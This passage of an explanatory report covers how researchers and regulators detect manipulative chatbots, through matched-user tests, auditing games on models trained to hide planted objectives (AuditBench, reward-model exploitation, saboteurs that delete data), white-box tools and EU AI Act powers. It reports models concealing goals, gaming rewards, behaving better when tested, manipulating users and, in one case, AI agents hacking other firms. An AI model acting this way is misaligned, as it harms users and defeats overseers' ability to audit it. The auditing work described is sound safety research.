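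*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did add a commercial motive, in the sponsored-flight experiment mentioned earlier. On average, the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to 64.1% of users whose details suggested a privileged background and 48.6% of those who seemed disadvantaged. In a related test, users asked to book a specific unsponsored flight, and some models brought up a sponsored alternative more often with disadvantaged users. When Llama 4 Maverick reasoned before replying, it did so with 53% of disadvantaged users and 31% of privileged ones.

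Wealth is convenient to study because prices are easy to compare. But selling more expensive flights to the rich isn't what people mainly fear from a manipulative chatbot, and researchers don't seem to have run comparable tests for loneliness, age or trust.

### What the tests can miss

Judges easily overlook what a reply leaves out. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights in the booking test, but when models brought up the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time. A judge that looked only for lies would have passed every reply. To catch omissions, a judge needs a list of what an honest reply would contain and access to the same facts as the chatbot.

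Subtle nudges are harder to catch. In one of the training experiments, a chatbot whose booking tool had failed encouraged the user's doubts about a film festival, and nothing it wrote was clearly wrong. An evaluator could adapt the matched test by keeping the user the same and varying whether the tool works. If the chatbot encouraged doubts only when the tool failed, it was probably covering up the failure.

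Simulated users are useful for eliciting a model's replies, but they don't reliably predict how people will react to them. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, four models read each conversation and the person's original belief, then predicted the person's belief afterwards. Predicted and actual changes in belief had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.46, and the average error was 14 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. Giving the models details such as the person's age and personality made little consistent difference. Simulation can also change the chatbot's behaviour. DeepMind found that its model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones.

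A person's vulnerability can also change from one message to another. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that susceptibility depended on how a message used authority, urgency or social pressure, even when the tasks were comparable. Someone who ignores a false deadline may still defer to a supposed expert, so a matched-user test should cover several kinds of request. The test can still miss any trait that the evaluator doesn't think to vary, such as favourite colour, which one model learned to use. An investigator agent, a model that searches for problems by itself, could try many more combinations.

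A model may also behave better if it recognises a test. CogManip's prompts included a section headed "User Vulnerabilities", which few real operators would write. GPT-5.4's low score might mean that it resists such instructions, or that it could tell the situation was artificial. Evaluators could make a test harder to recognise by starting from real requests, with the users' permission, and changing only the trait they want to test.

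A high score doesn't show what caused the behaviour. Kran and colleagues write in their abstract that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products". Their evidence includes the finding that GPT-4 showed brand bias in 64% of the relevant replies and Mistral 7B in 1%. But GPT-4 could have learned to praise OpenAI's products from the internet, where people often write about them, without anyone at OpenAI wanting it to.

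## Auditing a model for a hidden objective

Benchmarks and matched-user tests require someone to decide in advance what to look for, such as false deadlines or worse advice for anxious users. An audit is more open-ended because it aims to find out whether the model has a hidden objective at all and, if so, what it is. Someone auditing the budgeting assistant might not know whether it has a hidden objective involving loans, one involving politics, or none. They would experiment with the model until they noticed something odd, then form a guess and test it. They might use only black-box methods, which need just the model's inputs and outputs, or add white-box methods, which also inspect its internals.

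If an audit of a real product finds nothing, it is hard to tell whether the model is harmless or the auditor missed something. Researchers therefore practise on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants an objective in a model and other teams try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran an influential auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a model whose objective was to exploit flaws in the reward models that score replies during training. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 reward-model biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. They then trained it to act on most of these biases, and finally to hide what it was doing. This is similar to feedback gaming, because the model aimed for high scores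 instead of serving the user. Unlike manipulation, though, adding chocolate to a recipe doesn't exploit a weakness in anyone's reasoning.

Three of the four teams could examine the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. This suggests that access matters a great deal, though four teams are a very small sample. The training data included the documents about the biases, so a team that searched it well could find text that nearly stated the objective. If a company's chatbot had accidentally learned to exploit people, its training data would contain no such documents.

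In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a public version of the model, built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, for others to practise on (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). The public version also exploited five biases that they had left out of its demonstrations, so it seems to have learned the general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits. Automated questioning could get it to admit this aim before they trained it to hide the aim, but almost never afterwards. Marks and colleagues had obtained some clues with prompts that took their model out of its role as an assistant, for example by having it write the user's next message. Such prompts revealed almost nothing on the public version.

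Sheshadri and colleagues found one lead inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature was active when the model exploited a bias, but in the original Llama model the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers don't know whether it would have led an auditor to the hidden objective.

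In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and added two harmless models. An automated agent generated thousands of test conversations, and a researcher who reviewed the results correctly classified all five models within two hours.

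The agent's average scores and written summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual conversations, some of which included open statements of the plan, but the agent lost that evidence when it combined the conversations. A model that exploits a small minority of users would leave similar evidence, so auditors should read the most suspicious conversations themselves. But this game was much easier than an open search, because the researcher knew to look for sabotage and nobody had trained the models to hide it.

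### AuditBench

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which could repeat the search thousands of times with different tools. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways, producing 56 models, and trained every model not to confess to its planted behaviour.

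Four of the behaviours are close to what a manipulative product might do:

- The flattery model always flatters the user.
- The emotional-bond model tries to make users attached to it.
- The self-promotion model summarises information in ways that favour itself.
- The deferential model agrees with users even when they are wrong.

Others have less to do with users' weaknesses. They include a subtle preference for Russia's interests, scepticism about AI regulation, and a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

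The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In all 13 set-ups it could chat with the target model and give it instructions, and in 12 of them it also had an extra tool. At the end of each audit it submitted ten guesses, and an LLM judge counted the audit as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each set-up.

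| What the investigator had | How it worked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | The investigator asked questions and held conversations | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of three simple black-box tools | It could dictate the start of a reply, have the model write the user's messages, or have it continue a piece of plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and one of the same three tools, run by a helper model | The helper wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and collected all the results | 51.6–58.0% |
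| Chat and a set of ready-made tests | It could read 50 suspicious conversations that an automated tester had already held | 30.9% |
| Chat and "honesty steering", a white-box tool | The tool altered the model's internal activity to make it more candid | 22.3% |

The best tool, at 58.0%, had the helper model write fragments of text for the target to continue. Left to use the simple version by itself, the investigator ignored it in two-thirds of audits. Much of the improvement therefore came from using the tool thoroughly. (A March 2026 summary by Sheshadri and colleagues gives about 37% for ordinary chat. They later found an error in some of the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.)

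White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. On the models easiest to audit, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on models with stronger training against confession they lowered it slightly. Honesty steering often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but were useful in some cases. For one model that opposed AI regulation, they revealed features related to regulation and government, and the investigator found the behaviour in 8 of 16 audits instead of 1.

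Looking inside a model may still be useful despite these results. The raw output of white-box tools is long and noisy, and a more capable investigator might make better use of it. But the test was generous in other respects. The investigator needed only one correct guess out of ten, whereas someone investigating a real company would have to follow up all ten. All 56 models also had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a harmless model.

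### Constant and selective behaviour

The investigator reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion through chat alone, because the models showed them in nearly every reply. An auditor therefore needs no special access to detect a product that treats all its users badly, such as a companion app that pressures everyone to stay. De Freitas and colleagues showed this by saying goodbye to several companion apps.

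Behaviour that depended on the user's identity was much harder to find. The model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers treated everybody else normally, so ordinary chat rarely exposed it. With the helper tool that had the model write users' messages, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 audits of another. The model wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated people from different AI companies.

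This could help with the main weakness of matched-user tests, that the evaluator has to think of the right trait to vary. An auditor could have the budgeting assistant write hundreds of opening user messages, look for traits that come up unusually often, and run matched tests on those. If many of the messages came from users who couldn't sleep for worry, anxiety would be an obvious trait to test.

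This method might not work as well on a real product. Half of the conversations used to train one of the two versions came from scenarios about the planted behaviour, so its training data included many of the relevant users. If only 2% of an app's users were gameable, the messages the model wrote would probably show much less sign of them.

### Why the training method mattered

Success rates in AuditBench varied as much with how the researchers had planted a behaviour as with the auditing tool. They planted each behaviour by two methods. One trained the model on 40,000 invented documents describing an assistant with the behaviour, and the other trained it on 6,000 conversations, half from scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour and half ordinary. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

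A model trained on documents that describe its behaviour can repeat the description when a prompt gets past its training. A model trained on conversations has learned the behaviour but may never have read a description of it. Before any training against confession, the document-trained models admitted their behaviour in about 51% of test replies and the conversation-trained models in about 9%, according to the March summary by Sheshadri and colleagues.

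The audits followed the same pattern. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator's success rate was 51.3% on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, but 22.2% on conversation-trained models with the stronger training. On the latter group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most made the results worse.

The difference is especially large for the best tool, which has the model continue fragments of text. It succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of document-trained models. Since the four groups were the same size and the overall rate was 58.0%, its average on the conversation-trained models must have been only about 31%. The tool gets models to produce text like the documents they learned from, so it is less useful on models that weren't trained on documents.

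The budgeting assistant would be more like the conversation-trained models, because it would have learned from which replies led to sign-ups rather than from essays about an assistant that frightens anxious people. The lower figures are therefore the better guide to how hard it would be to audit, although an assistant that had accidentally learned to exploit people would probably not have been trained to deny it.

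### Comparing how likely the replies are

The AuditBench investigator looked for behaviour it could recognise, whereas Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, looked for traces of an intention in replies that seem innocent. The method, persona-header likelihood evaluation, uses a base model, a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to be an assistant. A base model can estimate how likely any piece of text is to follow another.

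Amram told a small model, Olmo 3 7B, that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to do so, and should therefore act helpful, harmless and honest. The model answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about a cashier who gives too much change. Amram removed any answers that hinted at the intention or seemed harmful. The base model then scored each remaining answer twice, once under a heading that described an assistant who "secretly wants to inflict harm upon the user" and once under a neutral description of an assistant who reads messages and replies.

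If *x* is an answer to the question *q*, *H* is the harmful description and *N* the neutral one, the score for one answer is

Λ(*x*) = log P(*x* | *H*, *q*) − log P(*x* | *N*, *q*)

where P is the probability the base model gives to that exact answer after that heading and question. A positive score means that the answer is more likely under the harmful description. One answer says very little, so Amram added up the scores for 30 answers to different questions:

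Λ(*x*₁) + Λ(*x*₂) + … + Λ(*x*₃₀)

A related comparison, between secret harm and a secret wish to become the user's closest friend, shows how faint the signal is. Asked about a group member who had done very little work, the secretly harmful model sensibly advised talking to the person privately and agreeing on a fair solution. That answer scored +0.7, meaning it was about twice as likely under the harmful description as under the friendly one. Amram read many such answers and found it very hard to see any intention in them.

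Amram measured success by AUC, the area under a standard curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. Here, AUC is the probability that the method gives a higher score to a batch of 30 answers from the secretly harmful model than to a batch from the same model without the secret instruction. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The base model achieved 0.94. Amram also showed ordinary chatbots the answers and the two possible instructions, and asked which instruction the model had been given for each answer. GPT-4.1 achieved 0.48, and the model that had written the answers achieved 0.36, which is worse than guessing.

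The method needs only the chatbot's replies and a base model, which can differ from the chatbot's own. It still scored 0.82 on Olmo's answers when using a base model from another family, Qwen2.5. An outsider could therefore try it on a commercial chatbot whose base model is secret, though Amram tested only small models from two families.

But the auditor has to supply the right hypothesis. When Amram offered six possible instructions, the base model, working from 30 answers, picked the correct one 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A vague heading about "a hidden intention" separated the secretly harmful answers from ordinary ones very well, but it separated the answers of a model that openly loved owls even better, so it was mostly detecting that the model had received some special instruction. Almost every commercial chatbot has a system prompt, so detecting one would not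 show whether the product was manipulative. A fairer test of the budgeting assistant would compare a specific description, such as "secretly wants users to borrow", with an honest description of a budgeting assistant for the same company.

In the main experiment, the intention also came from a prompt. Amram trained further models on the filtered answers and tested them without the prompt. The base model could still distinguish the secretly harmful group from the ordinary one, with an AUC of 0.94. This shows that training can pass on the trace, but the new models were no more harmful than the others, so it is not evidence that the method can find a working objective produced by training. Amram notes that trained-in objectives can be much harder to find, and that black-box audits of a model with a narrow secret loyalty largely failed.

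### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A developer usually has copies of a model from before and after a stage of training, and can check what changed. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of a model the same ordinary web text and compared how strongly each favoured every possible next word or part of a word. They then listed the words and parts of words that the newer version most often favoured more than the older one did, even where these didn't fit the text.

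They tried this on the public version of the auditing-game model. The list included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and several forms of "AI", and at least a third of the 52 biases had related words on it. An auditor who saw "chocolate" wouldn't immediately know what was wrong, but would have a reason to ask the model for recipes.

The choice of text matters because training may change a model's behaviour only in certain situations. The researchers found a bias about colour words in Spanish replies when they used Spanish or multilingual text. Similarly, a developer checking the budgeting assistant should compare its versions on conversations with worried borrowers as well as on random web pages. Words such as "tonight" and "hurry" might stand out in those conversations.

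Planted models make this kind of comparison look easier than it is, because training with only one narrow purpose leaves unusually clear traces. Kocher and colleagues made the task harder by mixing in up to twice as much unrelated text, and their method still did better than an earlier one. But *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found the same divide as AuditBench. One of its methods, which analyses changes in a model's parameters, gave large improvements on document-trained models but stayed close to the baseline on conversation-trained ones.

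### Searching for unusual features

White-box auditors can also look for features that similar models lack. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, built a library of features shared by four models, then examined what the library could not account for in a fifth. They planted three objectives in each of two models, one of which was to promote a fictional dessert brand. In all six searches, the top-ranked unexplained feature matched the planted objective. Intervening on the features they found also stopped the behaviour in every case, which is better evidence that the features caused it than a suggestive label would be.

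The brand promotion resembles hidden advertising, so this result is promising for auditing shopping assistants. But all three planted subjects were very distinctive, the other two being an obsolete theory of astronomy and a parody religion. Manipulation often lies in how a model talks about ordinary subjects. Every budgeting assistant will have features for loans, deadlines and worry, and a manipulative one would differ in how it combines them.

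### Training models to report their objectives

Auditing would be much simpler if an auditor could ask a model what it was trying to do and trust the answer. Several teams have tried to train models to answer honestly. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. The researchers then gave the model goals and told it to keep them secret. Some of these goals were against the user's interests, such as booking only flights with one expensive airline or getting the user to reveal an email address.

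After training on only 770 simple examples, the model achieved an almost perfect F1 score of 0.98 when asked whether it had a hidden objective. The original model always denied having one and scored 0. But the goals were in the model's instructions, so it only had to report what it had just read. A model that has learned from people's reactions how to exploit them has no such instruction to report.

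In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained known behaviours into hundreds of copies of a model, then trained a small add-on that made each copy describe its own behaviour. When they attached the add-on to AuditBench's models, which had not been used to train it, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time. With the next-best tool, it succeeded 53% of the time, according to figures that predate the correction to AuditBench.

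With the add-on, the public auditing-game model also admitted to 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without it. However, it never mentioned the objective behind them all, which was to get high scores from reward models. Similarly, the budgeting assistant might admit to using false deadlines and guilt trips without mentioning that its objective was to increase sign-ups. That admission would be very useful to a regulator, but it would not explain why the assistant behaved that way.

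Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, added an "honest persona" that reviews each reply after the main model has written it. On the same public model, the persona was right 96% of the time about whether a reply exploited one of the biases. An ordinary Llama model reviewing the same replies was right 72% of the time. The persona often named the fictional bias involved, so it seems to have drawn on what the main model had learned. The reported result comes from the best of several ways of asking for the review, so an auditor would probably get a slightly lower one.

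A model's confessions need checking, especially confessions of manipulation. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found that a model with no planted objective, when pressed to name a goal, sometimes invented one about maximising user engagement. Models are trained on a great deal of text about technology companies that want people's attention, so they can easily produce this story. If a companion chatbot says it wants to keep a user talking, an auditor should treat that as a hypothesis and test it, for example by comparing how it and an earlier version reply to users who are leaving.

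### Exploitation learned from real users

The makers of most planted models chose one behaviour and added it in a separate stage of training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such models may be easier to audit than those in which a problem develops more diffusely. While learning to write better and follow instructions, a chatbot trained on real users' reactions might also pick up many small habits, such as giving a little more praise or omitting a warning, and none of these need look like an objective on its own.

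The budgeting assistant might not have an objective in any meaningful sense. It could have learned to give anxious people false deadlines without internally representing commissions or sign-ups. Training would still have optimised it to exploit them, because the reward favoured those replies, but an auditor who searched for a hidden objective of selling loans could find nothing. Asking the assistant might not help either. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated user feedback nearly always justified their harmful advice as good for the user.

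A real case would be easier to audit in some ways. A model that learned by accident to exploit people has probably not been trained to conceal it. The developer also has earlier versions of the model to compare it with and real conversations to start from, including those of any users who complained. An auditor with the developer's cooperation could use these to choose which traits and situations to test.

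The more often an audit finds problems that exist, the more reassuring a clean result is. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that the budgeting assistant has a harmful hidden objective, and an audit finds nothing. If the audit would catch such an objective 86.6% of the time, as AuditBench's best tool did with the easiest models, the chance falls to about 3%. If it would catch it 22.2% of the time, the average for the hardest models, the chance falls only to about 16%. Nobody knows how often an audit would catch exploitation that a model learned gradually from real users.

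Models trained on simulated user feedback could provide a first estimate, because their harmful behaviour emerged from the reward without anyone specifying it. Researchers don't seem to have used them in a blind auditing game yet. One team could train a dozen chatbots on simulated customers, half with a reward that encouraged exploiting a small minority of them and half with a reward that didn't. One group of auditors would get only the finished chatbots, a second would also get the earlier versions, and a third would get both plus the training records. The harmless chatbots would show how often auditors raise false alarms, and comparing the groups would show how much each kind of access helps.

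## Developers' records, user outcomes and the legal power to inspect them

An outside auditor has to infer a chatbot's objective from its behaviour, but the company that trained it can look up what it rewarded, which versions it rejected and what happened to users afterwards. These records are the most direct evidence of what a model's training favoured. Companies publish few of them, and even a complete set needs careful reading.

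### What each record can prove

| Record | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reward definition, including code and weights | Which outcomes training pushed the model towards | A harmless-sounding reward can favour exploitation |
| Training data | Which replies earned high rewards, and where the examples came from | The model may go further than any example it saw |
| System prompts | Any goal the operator wrote down, and when | The template on file may differ from the text the model received |
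| Launch criteria | Which results could block a release, and who overruled them | Managers may not have followed the written criteria |
| A/B tests, which assign users to versions at random | Whether a new version changed what users did | A short test may record only sales or visits, averaged over everyone |
| Internal messages | What staff wanted, knew and worried about | A joke can look like a plan, and silence proves little |

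An investigator would naturally start with the reward, but its description may not reveal much. Suppose the budgeting company rewards its assistant for "resolving the user's problem". The code counts a problem as resolved when the user completes a task in the app. Applying for a loan is one of those tasks, but phoning the garage to ask about instalments isn't, so the model receives more reward for recommending the loan. An investigator would need the code and some of the rewarded conversations to discover this.

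The weights can also be misleading. Suppose 90% of the reward is a quality score between 0 and 1, and 10% is the chance that the user signs up. With anxious users, a false deadline raises sign-ups from 10% to 30%, as in the original example, which adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the reward. The quality scorer can't check the deadline, but it scores the reply 0.80 instead of 0.82 for being slightly pushy, which subtracts 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. The false deadline therefore raises the total reward by 0.002, even though sign-ups have a weight of only 10%. With calm users, it lowers both the quality score and the chance of a sign-up, because it annoys them.

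An investigator should therefore run the reward function as well as read it. They could write an honest reply and a manipulative one to the same anxious user, then see which scores higher. Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test to check whether Anthropic's preference model favoured unhealthy replies. Retraining a copy of the model without the sign-up term would provide stronger evidence but cost far more.

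Investigators need the full system prompt that the model received in particular conversations, including any stored notes about the user. A company could keep a bland template on file while its software adds "mention that the offer is limited" whenever those notes refer to debt.

Launch records matter because a company may choose a version for the wrong reasons, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic GPT-4o update. An investigator should ask about the rejected versions as well as the released one. If the budgeting company rejected six honest versions because each lowered sign-ups, the training reward would only partly explain its assistant's behaviour. A large company may keep these records in several places. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), one forum at Google DeepMind approves new models, while other reviewers approve the products that use them.

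Old A/B tests may be the most underused of these records, because an investigator can divide the results in ways the company never tried. If a new version of a model raised loan sign-ups sharply among people who had mentioned money worries but not among others, the investigator would have a reason to read those conversations. That difference wouldn't prove manipulation, because a clearer explanation of the loan might also appeal most to people who need money.

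Internal messages are the best evidence of what people at the company intended or foresaw. A message such as "The deadline line works really well on the worried ones" would be hard to explain away. However, staff may write "engagement" when they mean that people find the product useful, and they may never have mentioned a tactic that the model learned from the reward. The most convincing case would combine a reward that scores false deadlines above honest replies when users are anxious, successive saved versions of the model in which those deadlines become more common, and a message showing that somebody noticed.

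### Measuring harm after release

Records from before the launch can't show what happened to users afterwards. To find out, a company can keep a randomly chosen group of users on a version trained without the suspect reward, and compare their outcomes with everyone else's after several months. An ordinary A/B test often ends within days, which is too soon to show, for example, whether a borrower misses a payment.

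The company should compare everyone in the two groups, not just the people who borrowed. In the budgeting example, 10 of every 100 anxious users borrow after a plain explanation and 30 after a false deadline. Suppose one of the 10 who would have borrowed anyway regrets it, and so do 12 of the 20 extra borrowers. Then 1 in every 100 users regrets borrowing after the plain explanation, and 13 do after the false deadline. But the number of satisfied borrowers also rises, from 9 to 17, so a company that counted only them would think the false deadline was nearly twice as good.

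The choice of outcome matters as well:

- Delayed ratings are better than immediate ones, because flattery and false reassurance have had time to wear off. A company could ask three months later whether the user would make the same choice again.
- Regret is close to what people mean by harm, but users who never learn that the deadline was false may have no regrets.
- Spending is easy to measure and doesn't depend on memory. Late fees, refunds and cancelled subscriptions are more informative than total spending, which also rises when people like a product.
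- Time spent is ambiguous without other measures, since a lonely person may enjoy a long chat. It is more worrying if time increases while delayed ratings fall.

People who have left the app in anger or can't pay their bills may be the least likely to answer a survey. So the company should check whether response rates differ between the versions, and use repayment records to supply some of the missing data.

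Companies already do some monitoring. Google reports that it asks for user feedback, analyses logs and follows social media after a launch, partly to detect misuse. This should catch behaviour that annoys people, but it is less suited to detecting influence that they don't notice. Most people in the bookshop experiment didn't notice that a chatbot was steering them. Without a holdout group, it is also hard to tell whether a chatbot made people worse off or attracted people who were already struggling.

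People in the holdout group miss any real improvements in the new version, while everyone else may be exposed to harm from it. The company should decide in advance how much evidence of harm would make it end the test.

### Why vulnerable users need a separate analysis

Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and a new version doubles the share of them who end up with a debt they can't repay, from 10% to 20%. Among all other users the share stays at about 0.8%. The overall rate rises only from about 1.0% (0.98 × 0.8% + 0.02 × 10%) to about 1.2%.

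The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harm. The 7.84 comes from two conventional choices, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none (5% significance).

| Who the company compares | Old version | New version | People needed per group |
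|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1.0% | 1.2% | About 42,600 |
| Vulnerable users only | 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| Users flagged as vulnerable, when half the flags are wrong | 5.4% | 10.4% | About 450 |

A leading chatbot has enough users for any of these comparisons, but a small lender or a university team might not. Surveys require even more users because not everyone replies. If one person in twenty replies, a company would have to invite about 852,000 people per group to get 42,600 answers. Slight differences in who replied could also account for a difference of 0.2 percentage points, but would be much less likely to account for one of 10 points.

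A company that checks many groups of users will get some false alarms by chance, so it should choose the groups beforehand or repeat the test on new users before drawing conclusions.

The main drawback of analysing vulnerable users separately is the loss of privacy, because the company has to infer who is anxious, lonely or in debt. A manipulative assistant could use the same information to choose its targets. Even if the company is honest, fraudsters may try to steal the information.

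The last row of the table suggests that crude labels are good enough, so a short questionnaire that is right half the time could replace a detailed psychological profile of each person. Volunteers could complete one for an outside research team, which would match their answers to the company's outcome data and return only totals for each version, so the company would never learn who had said they were lonely. But people who volunteer may be less vulnerable than those who don't.

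EU law may allow this kind of work. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, that let companies process personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases. It isn't clear whether putting more pressure on anxious users would count as a bias.

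### What the EU prohibits

The EU's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities took effect in February 2025, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page confirms. The main ban, in Article 5(1)(a), applies only if four conditions hold together. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set them out:

1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
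2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as those designed, or objectively aiming, to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The ban can apply even if people notice the influence, provided they can't control or resist it, so manipulation doesn't have to be hidden under EU law, though some philosophers think it must be.

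An AI system can be banned for manipulation that nobody intended. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because its training data contains many of them, or because reinforcement learning from human feedback "can be 'gamed'" by using them. Incidental manipulative behaviour is exempt if the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

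A court could take a narrower view. The guidelines aren't binding, and the word "purposefully" in the law suggests that a purpose is required. The Commission itself wants the bans interpreted narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

Significant harm is likely to be the hardest condition to prove. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and the Commission considers how severe it is, whether it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The Commission's examples include a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour, and a wellbeing chatbot that encourages some users to exercise dangerously, against its provider's wishes.

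If the budgeting assistant operated in the EU, its false deadline would almost certainly count as deceptive, but a needless loan that costs someone $90 probably isn't significant harm. The Commission considers scale but says the effects on individuals should also be "material and significant in each case". An assistant that cost 100,000 people $90 each, or $9 million in total, might therefore fall outside the ban. It would be more likely to be banned if its loans led people into unmanageable debt.

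Consumer law looks more promising for the smaller losses because the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive doesn't require significant harm. According to the guidelines, the directive covers misleading practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy something. Even accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a way that distorts that decision.

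Under the AI Act's ban, authorities normally consider the average person within the group a system targets, and they can look at particular individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised. A company therefore couldn't defend itself simply by showing that its assistant treats the average customer well.

A second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It also applies only where there is significant harm. Severe debt might qualify, but a week of sleepless worry might not fit any of the categories, even if it made someone just as easy to exploit.

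### Who can demand the evidence in the EU

Under the amended Article 75, the European Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT. The office also supervises AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities would normally supervise a product such as a budgeting app built on another company's model.

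The AI Office gained strong powers in 2026 to investigate the products it supervises. Article 75a allows its officials to enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, and ask staff to explain them. The office can order a company to provide access to an AI system and to keep data and documents that it may need for an investigation. It can act on a complaint or on its own initiative, and can bring in independent experts.

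The power to order a company to keep its records may be especially useful. If the company deletes an early version of the model or the logs of an old A/B test, investigators may never be able to work out when the behaviour began. But the order helps only if someone becomes suspicious before the records are deleted. The right to enter premises is limited to the EU, and many of the companies that train leading models are American or Chinese, so remote inspections and orders for access may matter more for them.

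The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose AI models. Under Article 91, it can ask a developer for documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Article 92 doesn't mention retraining a copy of the model with a different reward, which would be the most informative test for detecting manipulation.

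These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They allow fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission says in its answers on enforcement that its first choice is informal technical discussions with developers. This is sensible when a company cooperates, but outsiders may learn little from the discussions.

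National authorities can investigate the company that runs the budgeting app, but the developer of the underlying model may hold some of the training records. If a national authority's investigation stalls, Article 75 lets it ask the AI Office to obtain information about the model. The office must then supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. This provision covers only AI systems that the law classifies as high-risk, which might not include a chat assistant for household budgets.

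The developers of the most advanced models have additional duties. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting them, and most of these developers have signed it. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, harmful manipulation is one of four risks they must always assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A company has to estimate how likely and severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and reduce it if not. The code also provides for monitoring after release and for outside evaluators.

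These assessments should create records that the AI Office can request. But a company might assess whether its model could help someone run a mass propaganda campaign, conclude that the risk is low, and never check how its own shopping assistant affects anxious customers. Regulators should ask for assessments of both risks.

Insiders may be the best source of leads. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the AI Office was hiring 38 more people and that the Commission had launched a confidential tool for whistleblowers. An engineer who has seen sign-ups rise among worried users can direct investigators to the right test, so they don't have to search years of files.

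The first reported use of the new powers is a case involving OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* covered in October 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, the AI Office was investigating the companies after their AI agents hacked other firms, and lawyers disagreed about how far the AI Act reached. The case does not concern manipulation, and there seems to be no public decision under the manipulation ban yet.

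### Federal and Californian rules in the United States

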